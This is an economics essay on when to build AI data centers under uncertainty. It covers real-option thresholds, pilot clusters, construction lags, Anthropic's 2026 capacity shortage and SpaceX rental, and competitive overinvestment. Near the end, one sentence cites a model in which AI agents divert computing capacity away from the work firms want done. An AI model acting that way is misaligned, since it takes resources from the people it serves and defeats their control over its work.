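Pindyck considers volatility of 20% or 30% conservative for many projects. With the inputs in the top row, a company should not build until the campus is worth twice its cost, and doubling the volatility nearly doubles the required value. But a payout rate of 20% removes most of the effect. As the payout rate, and with it the cost of delay, rises further, the required ratio of value to cost falls toward 1, and the ordinary net present value rule applies again.

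When the project's cost can also change, McDonald and Siegel show that the company should wait until the ratio of value to cost reaches a threshold. If chip prices rise and fall with demand for AI, this ratio is less volatile than the value alone. Suppose value has a volatility of 40%, cost has a volatility of 20%, and the correlation between them is 0.8. With the other inputs at 4%, the threshold is 2.5, compared with 3.7 when cost is fixed. A company that expects chips to become much cheaper relative to what they earn has an extra reason to wait.

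### Sudden changes in reliability

The threshold model assumes that the project's value, V, changes continuously, so a company can watch it approach the threshold and invest when it gets there. But reliability may affect value more abruptly. A customer stops checking the model's work once errors fall below some cutoff, so a small improvement near that cutoff could greatly increase how much work the customer hands over.

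Many customers may change their minds at once after a new model comes out, a regulator approves unsupervised use, or a serious accident makes insurers withdraw cover. A model with jumps represents such events better than one with smooth drift, which would suit demand if every customer had a different cutoff and the individual changes averaged out. Economists already use jumps to model related quantities. For example, *AI for AI* (2026), a study of investment in power supply, treats new data-center demand as separate arrivals of 225 MW, about 26 a year.

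When the value of a campus jumps, a company loses the chance to invest exactly at the threshold. A breakthrough may lift the value far above the threshold before the company can act, and many builders will then want chips and grid connections at the same time. If a company has already built at the threshold, its campus may suddenly lose half its value after a failure.

McDonald and Siegel also study the case in which V can suddenly fall to zero. A yearly chance λ of collapse has the same effect on the threshold as adding λ to the interest rate while holding the project's expected growth before a collapse fixed. With volatility of 40% and the other inputs at 4%, a 10% yearly chance of collapse lowers the threshold from 3.7 to 2.1.

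The risk of collapse is a reason to invest sooner because V already takes that risk into account. A project that may soon become worthless can be worth a lot today only if it pays its owner quickly, so each year of waiting gives up more income. If faster growth compensates the owner for the risk instead, and the payout rate stays at 4%, the threshold rises to 5.9.

How a possible collapse affects the timing of the investment therefore depends on when a campus earns its revenue. If customers are ready to pay for the whole campus on the first day, the owner can recover much of the cost before models fall short of expectations or a better technology replaces them. If most of the value depends on models becoming reliable several years from now, the same risk is a reason to wait.

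### Evidence on AI and delayed investment

If companies follow this logic, those most uncertain about AI should hold back irreversible spending. Some evidence suggests they do, although it mainly concerns businesses that might use AI rather than those that build data centers. According to Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues (2026) found in *Awaiting the Prompt?* that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They attribute the reduction to uncertainty and the option to wait. But exposed firms might also have invested less because they expected AI to make their existing products less profitable.

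More recent data count against the idea that AI uncertainty generally delays investment. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measured firms' exposure to AI in September 2025 and compared it with their later investment. Capital expenditure grew faster at more exposed firms over three quarters ending between October 2025 and June 2026. Research spending did not differ significantly once the study controlled for other factors. These results do not rule out a delay at some firms, because exposure can also raise expected profits, which encourages investment.

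*The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (Reyes, 2026) measures AI uncertainty with an index built from newspaper articles that mention AI, the economy and uncertainty together. The index rose around events such as the releases of GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Increases in AI uncertainty led to lower share prices, hours worked and wages, with smaller and shorter-lived effects on employment and output. These results do not show that anyone postponed building a data center.

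Oil prices fell in the mid-1980s while uncertainty about future prices rose. Pindyck reports that oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases and other oil-bearing land, yet spent less on developing it. They were buying the option to develop the land later. AI companies acting this way would acquire sites and grid connections but delay buying chips. Google instead spends most of its infrastructure budget on computing equipment. This could mean that its managers believe delay is very costly, or that they are giving too little weight to the option to wait.

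Economic models can show how uncertainty might slow AI investment, though their results depend on their assumptions. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and economic growth, normally assumes a planner who knows in advance how much computing it takes to automate each share of the economy's tasks. An optional module instead gives the planner several possible curves for this relationship. The curves match at first, but on all except the true one, automation levels off before it is complete. As the planner trains larger models, it can rule out the curves that no longer fit. Until then, it invests less or later than it would with full knowledge.

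The true curve in *GATE* always leads to full automation, so the module can show how caution slows growth but not how it could prevent a wasteful buildout. The planner also learns by training larger models, so it cannot learn everything by waiting, as the next section discusses.

Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, models the potential business customers of data centers. A business can deploy AI fully now, run a small pilot, or wait. Full deployment earns money immediately, but the installed system benefits only partly from later improvements in AI unless the business pays to rebuild it. Faster expected progress makes AI more valuable, but it can also make deploying now less attractive relative to deploying later.

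In one of Tewari's examples, an installed system captures 20% of later improvements in AI quality. Today's AI has a quality of 1, and businesses expect it to reach either 1.8 or 2.4 in the next period. The values below are in arbitrary units.

| Expected quality of future AI | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Faster progress raises the value of all three choices but helps deployment least. If the system could capture 90% of later improvement, deploying now would be worth 0.947 at the higher rate of progress and would become the best choice. Tewari chose the numbers to illustrate the argument, so they can't be used to estimate how many businesses are in each position.

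Faster progress in AI does not always bring data-center builders revenue sooner. If customers expect much better models next year, they may run pilots now and postpone the large deployments that would fill a new campus. Better models are less of a problem for the campus itself, since they can often run on existing chips. But the owner would have to pay to replace those chips to benefit from better ones.

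### Whether managers can estimate the inputs

A practical objection to this theory is that nobody knows the right numbers to use. Pindyck's preferred method requires a traded asset, or combination of assets, whose price moves exactly with the project's value. Oil futures are a close match for an oil field, but an AI campus has no obvious equivalent because shares in companies such as Amazon and Google also reflect shopping, advertising and other businesses. Pindyck says that without a match, no theory determines the correct discount rate unless one makes restrictive assumptions about investors' or managers' attitudes to risk.

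The formula is also very sensitive to its inputs. At 20% volatility, raising the interest rate from 4% to 8% increases the threshold from 2.0 to 2.8 if the payout rate stays the same. If the project's expected growth stays the same instead, the payout rate rises too, and the threshold falls to 1.6. Managers can probably find reasonable-looking inputs to support either building or waiting, whichever they prefer.

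This is a good reason not to rely on the formula for an exact threshold. But the ordinary net present value rule has the same problem, because it also needs a forecast and a discount rate. It also values the option to wait at zero, which is accurate only if the company cannot delay or would learn nothing by delaying.

A company can still use the theory by asking how wrong its estimates would have to be to change the decision. The table below varies the chance of the good case and the cost of delay for the $41 billion campus.

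| Chance of good case | Build now | Wait, if delay costs only interest | Wait, if delay also destroys 30% of good-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$6.0 billion | $7.9 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 50% | $4.0 billion | $13.2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 70% | $14.0 billion | $18.5 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 90% | $24.0 billion | $23.7 billion | $6.5 billion |

If delay costs only interest, the company should wait unless it thinks the good case is at least 89% likely. Few people could defend that much confidence about model reliability, so the company can decide to wait without a precise forecast. If delay also reduces the good-case value by 30%, the cutoff falls to 49%, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to build.

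Building a campus that turns out to be unnecessary loses $21 billion. Waiting when the good case is certain costs $2.6 billion if the only penalty is interest, but $21.7 billion if the delay also destroys 30% of the value.

The company must also be able to build next year. Tewari cites Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal's warning that a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if the firm has a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses and a meaningful decision still to make. A company without a site or a prospect of grid power may have no such right. If it does have that right, it should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to build, or it may keep waiting after the answer is clear.

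## When building early is worth more than waiting

In the two-date example, waiting made sense for the company because everyone would learn within a year whether models had become reliable. Suppose instead that nobody learns anything new during that year. The company then faces the same choice with the same odds a year later. Waiting is worth $4 billion discounted by a year, or about $3.6 billion, so building now is slightly better.

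Someone has to do research, train models or try them on real work to resolve the uncertainty about model reliability. The case for waiting depends on whether this will happen without the company's money.

### Where evidence about reliability comes from

Some evidence comes from research that continues whether or not the company builds. For example, a university group might find a better way to make models flag doubtful answers. The company can read about this for free, so the option to wait keeps its full value.

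Other evidence comes from training larger models, as in Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE*. If reliability depends on scale, someone has to build the cluster before anyone can know how reliable those models are. But every company that hears the result can learn from it, so each would prefer that another company pay for the cluster.

The rest of the evidence comes from use, and gathering much of it depends more on people than on chips. If a model completes n representative tasks without a mistake, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. The earlier customer who loses $500 from each uncaught error needs about 90 tasks without a mistake to show that the model meets the 3.3% cutoff for unchecked work, while a customer who loses $50,000 needs about 10,000 to show that it meets the 0.03% cutoff. Existing data centers can easily run either test.

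Small tests reveal much less than wide use does about rare failures that hit many firms at once, or about whether insurers and regulators will accept unsupervised AI work. Wide use requires computing capacity, so a company may have to build before it can learn these things. Still, a company that says it is building to learn should be able to name something it would learn from the new campus that it couldn't learn from existing ones. This argument for building early is much stronger for the first large cluster of a new kind than for another ordinary one.

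### Paying for the answer

Suppose a $2 billion pilot cluster, about 49 MW at Van Nieuwerburgh's cost per gigawatt, would show within a year whether customers will rely on the models, and nothing else would. The company builds the full campus only if the pilot succeeds. In billions of dollars, this plan is worth

−2 + ½ × (70 − 41)/1.1 = 11.2

The pilot is a much better choice than building the whole campus now, and would remain so at any cost up to $9.2 billion.

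Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman set out the theory in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981). In the projects they study, each stage costs money and reveals more about the final value, and the sponsor can stop after any stage. They show that the early stages can be worth paying for even when the whole project has a negative net present value. The same is true in the example when the good case is unlikely.

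| Chance of good case | Build the campus now | Wait a year without news | Run the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$16.0 billion | $0 | $0.6 billion |
| 30% | −$6.0 billion | $0 | $5.9 billion |
| 50% | $4.0 billion | $3.6 billion | $11.2 billion |
| 90% | $24.0 billion | $21.8 billion | $21.7 billion |

The pilot is the best of the three options if the chance of the good case is between about 8% and 80%. A company that puts the chance lower should do nothing, and one that puts it higher should build the whole campus.

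At even odds, building now is better than running a pilot first if the year spent on the pilot destroys more than about 23% of the good-case value, or if the pilot points to the true outcome less than about 68% of the time. For example, a pilot with enthusiastic programmers could easily mislead a company about hospitals.

In *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1993), Pindyck distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. Uncertainty about input prices is a reason to wait, because those prices change whether or not the company invests. Technical uncertainty, which is about how hard the project will be, is a reason to start, because the company can resolve it only by doing the work.

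Suppose a project will be worth $8 billion when finished. The first stage costs $3 billion, and there is an even chance that the project will then need another $12 billion. The company can find out only by building the first stage, not by waiting. The expected total cost is $9 billion, so a company that had to finish would lose $1 billion on average. A company that can stop after the first stage gains $1 billion on average, ignoring interest, because it never pays the $12 billion.

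A company building an AI campus can learn next year's chip prices by waiting, but it may have to connect hundreds of thousands of chips to learn whether a new network can handle that many.

### When construction takes years

A company that waits for good news before it starts building must then wait for its campus to be finished, so the longer construction takes, the more it loses by waiting. But a longer construction period also means that a company starting today has to guess demand further into the future.

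In *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (1987), Saman Majd and Pindyck model a company that can spend only so much each year, earns nothing until its project is complete, and can pause whenever the outlook worsens. Each payment buys little more than the right to make the next one. They find that the ordinary net present value rule can lead to heavy overinvestment even with moderate uncertainty, and that greater uncertainty reduces spending.

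*Investment Lags* (Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange, 1996) shows that greater uncertainty can lead a company to invest sooner when projects take a long time to produce revenue and can be abandoned. The company can limit its loss by abandoning the project if demand disappoints, but if it hasn't started when demand takes off, it will miss sales while it builds.

Building early can also be worth more than waiting in the campus example. Suppose the company spends $13 billion on the building and power connection now and $28 billion on computing equipment in a year, just after learning whether models are reliable. The campus opens as soon as the equipment is installed. If the campus would be worth only $20 billion, the company abandons it and loses the $13 billion. A company that waits to learn this before starting opens a year later, which reduces the good-case value by 20%.

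| Good case | Bad case | Start now | Wait for the news | Advantage of starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $30 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.4 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $70 billion | $20 billion | $6.1 billion | $5.7 billion | $0.4 billion |
| $80 billion | $10 billion | $10.6 billion | $9.0 billion | $1.7 billion |

The average outcome is the same in every row, but the advantage of starting now grows as the two cases move apart. This depends on the company being free to stop. If it had to buy the equipment regardless of the news, starting now would be worth $2.5 billion in every row, and waiting would be clearly better in the last two. A builder that cites construction time as a reason to start early should therefore avoid committing to the chips at the same time.

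### Anthropic runs short of capacity

Anthropic faced this choice in 2026. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, why the company was not buying enough capacity for its most optimistic forecast. Amodei had a hunch, at about even odds, that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. He found it harder to predict how soon revenue would follow, and said it might take a year or two, or conceivably five.

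Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annualized $10 billion. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Since data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, the company had to decide early how much capacity it wanted for 2027. Matching the forecast would have meant paying $1 trillion a year for five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the forecast growth came a year late.

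Anthropic bought enough computing capacity for strong growth, but not for a tenfold increase every year. Amodei thought some competitors were taking risks they did not understand.

Unsold capacity still has value to an AI developer, which can use the chips for research. Amodei gave a simplified example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on computing and uses half of it to serve customers, earning $150 billion in revenue and $50 billion in profit. If demand is half as large, revenue falls to $75 billion and the company loses $25 billion, but three-quarters of its chips are free for research. If demand is 50% larger than expected, profit rises to $125 billion and only a quarter of the chips are left for research. Developers can thus be most profitable in the years when they bought too little computing. Extra research computing has diminishing returns, so it only partly makes up for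 missing revenue.

Amodei said in May that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but that its revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualized basis, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*. At that rate, revenue roughly tripled in three months, whereas tenfold annual growth would have raised it by about 78%. After one quarter, Anthropic therefore needed to serve about 70% more business than planned. Its revenue run rate passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

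Anthropic responded to the shortage with aggressive usage limits and a shift toward usage-based pricing, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Some users said they were canceling their subscriptions. The shortage was only part of the reason, since Anthropic also admitted that three bugs had made its coding agent, Claude Code, perform worse for several weeks.

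On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. It expected access within the month and immediately doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits for most paying subscribers. Anthropic's larger deals would take longer to add capacity. Its agreement with Google and Broadcom covers 5 GW, starting in 2027, and its agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 GW, including nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026.

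SpaceX soon disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 under an expanded deal, with a lower rate for the first two months. Either company could leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, Anthropic had signed further deals for access to up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX computing through 2029, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

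### Why SpaceX had capacity to rent

Anthropic could buy computing capacity late only because SpaceX had already built Colossus 1. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company could lease out the site because it had moved its own training to a newer one, Colossus 2.

*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX could not make the site work for its own model, Grok. Communication between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than 10 miles away was too slow, and the site had aging network equipment and a mixture of chip generations. SpaceX found these problems when it tried to connect the sites, which makes them an example of the technical uncertainty Pindyck describes. The capacity was a poor fit for SpaceX's training plans but still useful to Anthropic, which needed chips to serve customers.

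The arrangement also has a weakness for Anthropic, because SpaceX can end it too. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term. Under the terms Anthropic disclosed in October, either side can first give notice in January 2027 on one agreement and in March on the other. If SpaceX wants its chips back before Anthropic's long-term capacity arrives, Anthropic could be short of capacity again.

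### What buying late cost

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of the price of waiting. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the third-quarter loss followed an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company attributed the $567 million loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of noncash charges for matching donations. The short-term computing cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under long contracts.

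The company's computing costs rose from 48 cents to 58 cents per dollar of revenue (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Its operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Anthropic did not disclose the size of the premium, but chip rental prices allow a rough guess. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that a typical long-term price for Nvidia's H100 chip had been about $2 an hour and that some AI developers were now paying as much as $2.40. The podcast's host put the markup for late buyers at about 50%. A premium of 20% to 50% would account for $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion of the $5.0 billion, or 5% to 10% of the quarter's revenue.

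That doesn't include sales lost in the spring. In a later interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel estimated that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million a year per megawatt, while a megawatt cost $10–15 million. At those rates, a three-month shortage of 300 MW would cost up to $3.8 billion in sales, or about $3 billion after paying for the computing. Anthropic was probably earning less per megawatt when the shortage began, so its loss may have been smaller.

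### Whether Anthropic was too cautious

Dylan Patel thought Anthropic had made a serious mistake by waiting. OpenAI had signed large deals early, including with inexperienced companies such as SoftBank Energy, which had never built a data center. Anthropic would now have to turn to suppliers it had previously avoided, pay more for short contracts, or share revenue with the cloud companies that ran its models. A developer with a five-year contract at the old, lower price would have better margins.

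OpenAI's approach also had drawbacks. Patel said that suppliers refused to sign with OpenAI for about four months because it did not have the money. Shares in its suppliers Oracle and CoreWeave fell as investors doubted that OpenAI could pay. Investors regained confidence only after OpenAI raised $110 billion.

The early deals don't seem to have given OpenAI a lasting lead in capacity. In the later interview, Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic had both started 2026 with about 2 GW and would end it with more than 5 GW. OpenAI's revenue run rate has barely grown in recent months and is well below Anthropic's. Early capacity lets a developer meet demand from customers but doesn't create that demand. We can't tell from these figures whether OpenAI ordered too much, because it also uses capacity for research that may be useful later.

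Nor do they settle whether Anthropic ordered too little. A decision can be sensible and still turn out badly, so the fair test is what Anthropic knew in February. Economists and retailers use a model called the newsvendor problem for similar decisions. A newsvendor has to order papers before knowing how many customers will come, and the best order covers demand in a share of outcomes equal to

u/(u + o)

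where u is the cost of ordering one unit too few and o is the cost of ordering one too many.

In Amodei's simplified example, each dollar of computing for customers brings in $3. Buying a dollar too little therefore costs $2 in profit, while buying a dollar too much wastes $1, ignoring its value for research. How much to buy depends heavily on what happens after a company buys too little or too much.

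| Situation | Cost of $1 too little | Cost of $1 too much | Share of outcomes to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late supply | $2.00 | $1.00 | 67% |
| Late supply at a 50% premium | $0.50 | $1.00 | 33% |
| No late supply, and overbuying threatens the firm's survival | $2.00 | $3.00 | 40% |

The $3 in the last row is an arbitrary allowance for bankruptcy. In the first situation, Anthropic should have ordered enough for a fairly optimistic forecast. In the other two, it should have been cautious. Amodei had explicitly made the bankruptcy argument, but the late-supply argument is available mostly in hindsight, because in February Anthropic could not count on a competitor having 300 MW to rent out.

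Dwarkesh Patel raised a different objection, based on what Amodei believed at the time. A company that believed powerful AI was probably only a couple of years away and would soon earn trillions of dollars should have bought far more infrastructure. Amodei answered that customers take time to adopt even very capable models and that an error of one year would be fatal. His answer is consistent with that belief as long as the date of the revenue is much less certain than its eventual size.

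Anthropic's caution looks defensible. Building too little cost it perhaps a few billion dollars and annoyed some customers, whereas building too much could have ended the company. But Anthropic was lucky that SpaceX had made a different choice, and the strategy would not work for the whole industry. If every developer had waited to see how demand changed before building, none of them could have found a spare data center to rent.

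Anthropic has since committed roughly $900 billion, but about $213.8 billion of that is in deals that one side can still terminate or that depend on conditions such as a supplier finding the money to build, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In a program called Anthropic Direct, the company leases space in dedicated data centers early and delays committing to chips until it knows more about its needs. This fits the lesson from construction lags, because the company starts the slow part before the uncertainty is resolved and defers much of the cost.

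### What the spending implies about beliefs

Amodei explained Anthropic's reasoning in public, but most builders reveal much less. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) start from what the five American hyperscalers spend and ask how much more productive AI would have to become for that spending to break even.

The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. Wachter and Wachter assume that this just replaced worn-out equipment and that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so the companies owned $620 billion of it. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including forecasts for 2026 and estimates for 2027. If productivity rises by a factor m, the companies want m times as much equipment. They have to buy the addition and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years, so

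2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + m − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × m)

which gives m ≈ 2.7. By this reckoning, managers are spending as if productivity in the AI sector had risen to 2.7 times its previous level. The figure ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

This is an estimate of what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point out that the spending could be a bubble, or that each company could be building for a market share that they cannot all win. Managers might also be too cautious, in which case the true gain is larger than their spending implies.

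The result is also sensitive to the starting point, since some of the 2022 spending went to warehouses and ordinary cloud services. If only half of the 2022 total was for AI and the other half has stayed constant, the same formula gives 4.4 instead of 2.7. The companies have also raised their plans since the paper appeared in June. The paper's 2026 forecasts for the four companies other than Oracle total $690 billion, $30–50 billion less than those companies planned in October.

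Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. Companies have to install equipment before they know whether the jump will arrive, so the possibility alone raises the amount of equipment they want from $1.7 trillion to $3.0 trillion. If no further jump comes, AI adds about 5 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. If both come, it adds 40 to 58 points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

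The model favors early building partly because it does not treat investment as irreversible. In its simplest version, companies can shed the extra equipment at no loss if the jump they built for never comes. Real companies cannot, so they should want a margin above break-even before giving up the option to wait. If they insist on that margin, their spending implies that they expect a gain larger than 2.7. If they are building partly to learn or to stay ahead of competitors, a smaller gain would explain their spending.

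A hyperscaler that builds for Anthropic under a long contract does not need a view on how reliable models will become, as long as it trusts Anthropic to pay. Some of the optimism that Wachter and Wachter find in the hyperscalers' accounts may therefore be their tenants' optimism, with the hyperscalers taking on the risk that those tenants cannot pay.

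## How competition shortens the wait

So far, the company with the $41 billion campus has had no competitors. If a rival can build first and take some of its customers, the company loses more by waiting. Competing companies may then build sooner than would be best for them as a group, or for society.

Suppose two identical companies each face the two-date choice, in which building now is worth $4 billion and waiting for news about reliability is worth $13.2 billion. A company that builds a year ahead of the other also takes $12 billion of business from it, an invented figure. In billions of dollars, one company's choices are worth

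| | Rival waits | Rival builds now |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Wait | 13.2 | 1.2 |

Building now is worth $2.8 billion more than waiting, whatever the rival does, so both companies build and gain $4 billion each. If both had waited, each could have expected $13.2 billion. They lose the value of waiting through preemption, which means investing early to get ahead of a rival or keep it out, even though neither is too optimistic about reliability.

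### The leader's payoff and the follower's

When companies can build on any date, each has to decide how early it is willing to build. In the threshold model with 20% volatility and interest and payout rates both at 4%, a company without rivals would wait until the campus was worth $82 billion, twice its cost. V is the value of a campus that has no competitor. If a second campus split the same business, each would be worth half of V.

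Once the leader has built, the follower has nobody left to race. It can wait until its half is worth $82 billion, which happens when V reaches $164 billion, and it then makes a profit of $41 billion. Before that, its position is worth

F = 41 × (V/164)²

The squared term reduces the profit to allow for the time V may take to get there and the chance that it never does.

The leader pays $41 billion today and has the business to itself until the follower builds. It then loses half of $164 billion, so its position today is worth

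L = V − 41 − 82 × (V/164)²

| Value of a lone campus, V | Leading is worth | Following is worth |
|---|---|---|
| $50.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $3.8 billion |
| $54.7 billion | $4.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
| $60.0 billion | $8.0 billion | $5.5 billion |
| $70.0 billion | $14.1 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $82.0 billion | $20.5 billion | $10.3 billion |

A company that expects its rival to build when V reaches $82 billion should build at $81 billion, because leading is worth about twice as much as following. The rival should then build at $80 billion, and so on. Below $54.7 billion, following is worth more than leading, so the undercutting stops there.

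At that value, the option would be worth $18.2 billion to a company without rivals. With two competitors, each company's position is worth $4.6 billion, so competition eliminates about half of the total value.

How far the threshold falls depends on how much each campus reduces the other's value. If each is worth a share s of V once both exist, the first company builds when V reaches $82/(2 − s) billion. When s is 1, the campuses do not compete and the first company waits for the full $82 billion. When s is 0, only the first campus can make money, and the threshold falls to its $41 billion cost. The company then follows the ordinary net present value rule and expects no profit.

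Uncertainty still delays investment in this game. Doubling the volatility to 40% raises the investment threshold from $54.7 billion to about $93 billion with a rival, and from $82 billion to $153 billion without one.

### When rivals hold back

Building first creates a lead only if the rival cannot catch up immediately. Suppose that in the two-date example the rival sees construction begin and can start the same day. It will, because it then gets $4 billion instead of $1.2 billion. The first company also gets $4 billion instead of $13.2 billion, so it has no reason to start, and both companies wait.

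Helen Weeds (2002) found a similar result for companies competing for a patent of uncertain value. When the uncertainty is great enough, each company holds back for fear of starting a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) repeats Weeds's comparison of these companies to marathon runners, who pace one another and put off the sprint until the course ahead clears. Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort (2003) studied the same tension between getting ahead and avoiding the cost of a failed technology.

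In Steven Grenadier's 1996 model of property development, fear of being preempted could lead developers to stop waiting and build in a burst, even while demand was falling. In 2002, Grenadier found that competition among several firms could push investment close to the ordinary net present value rule.

Companies may also wait so that a rival pays to find out whether customers will rely on the models. In the two-date example, if building is the only way to find out, a company does better to follow than to lead when the lead is worth less than about $4.6 billion.

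### Which conditions AI meets

AI is uncertain enough for rival companies to all delay investing, but other conditions favor preemption. Construction and grid connections take too long for rivals to match a new campus quickly, and a company that orders scarce chips and electricity early may make its rivals wait for theirs. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* warns that shortages can amplify overinvestment because companies try to secure future capacity through long contracts.

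How long a lead lasts is less clear. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that an AI developer with 27% of the market raises its share to 46% by moving 0.3 standard deviations ahead of its rivals in capability, and drops to 14% by falling equally far behind. Each developer therefore prefers to jump ahead or fall back rather than keep pace. In the paper's simulated race, the lead changes hands two to three times a year when releases are expensive and eight to twelve times when they are cheap. A data center campus lasts for years, so its owner can't assume that a lead in models will last long enough to pay for it.

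Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, have also repeatedly caught up with the best models within months, according to *The Great AI Game*, a study by the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) expect incumbents' dominance to last longer. They argue that the cost of switching systems could keep customers from leaving even when better alternatives appear. They also note that chips have short useful lives, so a bust would not leave new competitors with cheap capacity they could use for long.

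So far, customers seem fairly willing to switch providers, and Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue. This looks more like a series of valuable but temporary leads than a market that one company will win permanently. But companies may overbuild anyway, because they act on what they expect the market to become. The BIS thinks companies may be racing to invest partly because they expect only a few to dominate.

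### The BIS estimate of overinvestment

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, estimates this effect. In the model, AI companies compete for a few dominant positions. A company that spends more improves its chances of winning one, partly by reducing its rivals' chances. The company counts the whole improvement as a gain, although the sector gains less.

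The model uses data from company accounts and disclosed deals. In its conservative baseline, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. This rises to around three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices increase use by less. If these ratios applied evenly to what the four largest spenders plan to invest this year, about $240 billion would be excess in the baseline and nearly $490 billion in the worse case.

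Companies in the model finance part of this investment with debt and with stakes in one another. If revenue disappoints, some of them have to sell their AI hardware. The hardware is specialized, so the likely buyers are other AI companies in similar trouble. Prices therefore fall sharply, and more debt means larger losses. The rush to commit early also makes a bust more likely, because only a large productivity gain can sustain the boom.

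The BIS's annual report uses a contest model of this kind to compare a scenario in which AI brings in all the revenue companies expect with one in which its productivity is 50% lower and investors withdraw some financing. As competition pushes spending higher, the sector's surplus shrinks, and in adverse scenarios it can become negative.

### Whether the estimate counts users' benefits

Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as efficient. Suppose five companies spend a total of X billion dollars on capacity, and every company's capacity is equally useful. Together they earn 60√X billion dollars in revenue over the life of the equipment, divided in proportion to their spending. This invented example is simpler than the BIS model. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

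| Outcome | Total spending | Revenue | Companies' profit | Users' gain beyond what they pay | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit for the sector | 900 | 1,800 | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Five companies compete | 2,916 | 3,240 | 324 | 3,240 | 3,564 |
| Highest total gain | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0 | 3,600 | 3,600 |

Competition makes the companies spend 3.2 times the amount that would maximize their joint profit. The last dollar each company spends earns it a dollar of revenue, but 44 cents of that is revenue its rivals lose. Users benefit from the lower prices, though, and when their gains are included, the companies spend about a fifth too little.

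The BIS's annual report defines the sector's surplus as revenue minus capital expenditure and debt service, which leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay. The working paper calls its benchmark socially efficient, but if that benchmark also leaves out users' gains, the true excess is less than 50% and might not exist.

However, the five-company example favors the builders. When a few companies win most of the business, users get little from the losers' specialized chips. The example also ignores the damage from a bust. It is therefore much more certain that competition makes companies build too much for their joint profits than that they are building 50% too much for society.

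More capacity may also be worth less to society than to its owner if AI systems are unreliable. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents a model in which AI agents divert some computing capacity from the work firms want done. In this model, private and social returns to investment can differ, and the effect of extra capacity on welfare depends on which sector receives it.

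### Circular stakes

A developer can start competing before it has enough cash if its suppliers invest in it. In circular financing, a chip maker or cloud company takes a stake in an AI developer, which commits to buying the investor's chips or computing. According to Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), Nvidia committed in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI for new data centers, and OpenAI committed to filling them with millions of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia". Another chip maker, AMD, gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as part of a deal to deploy its chips.

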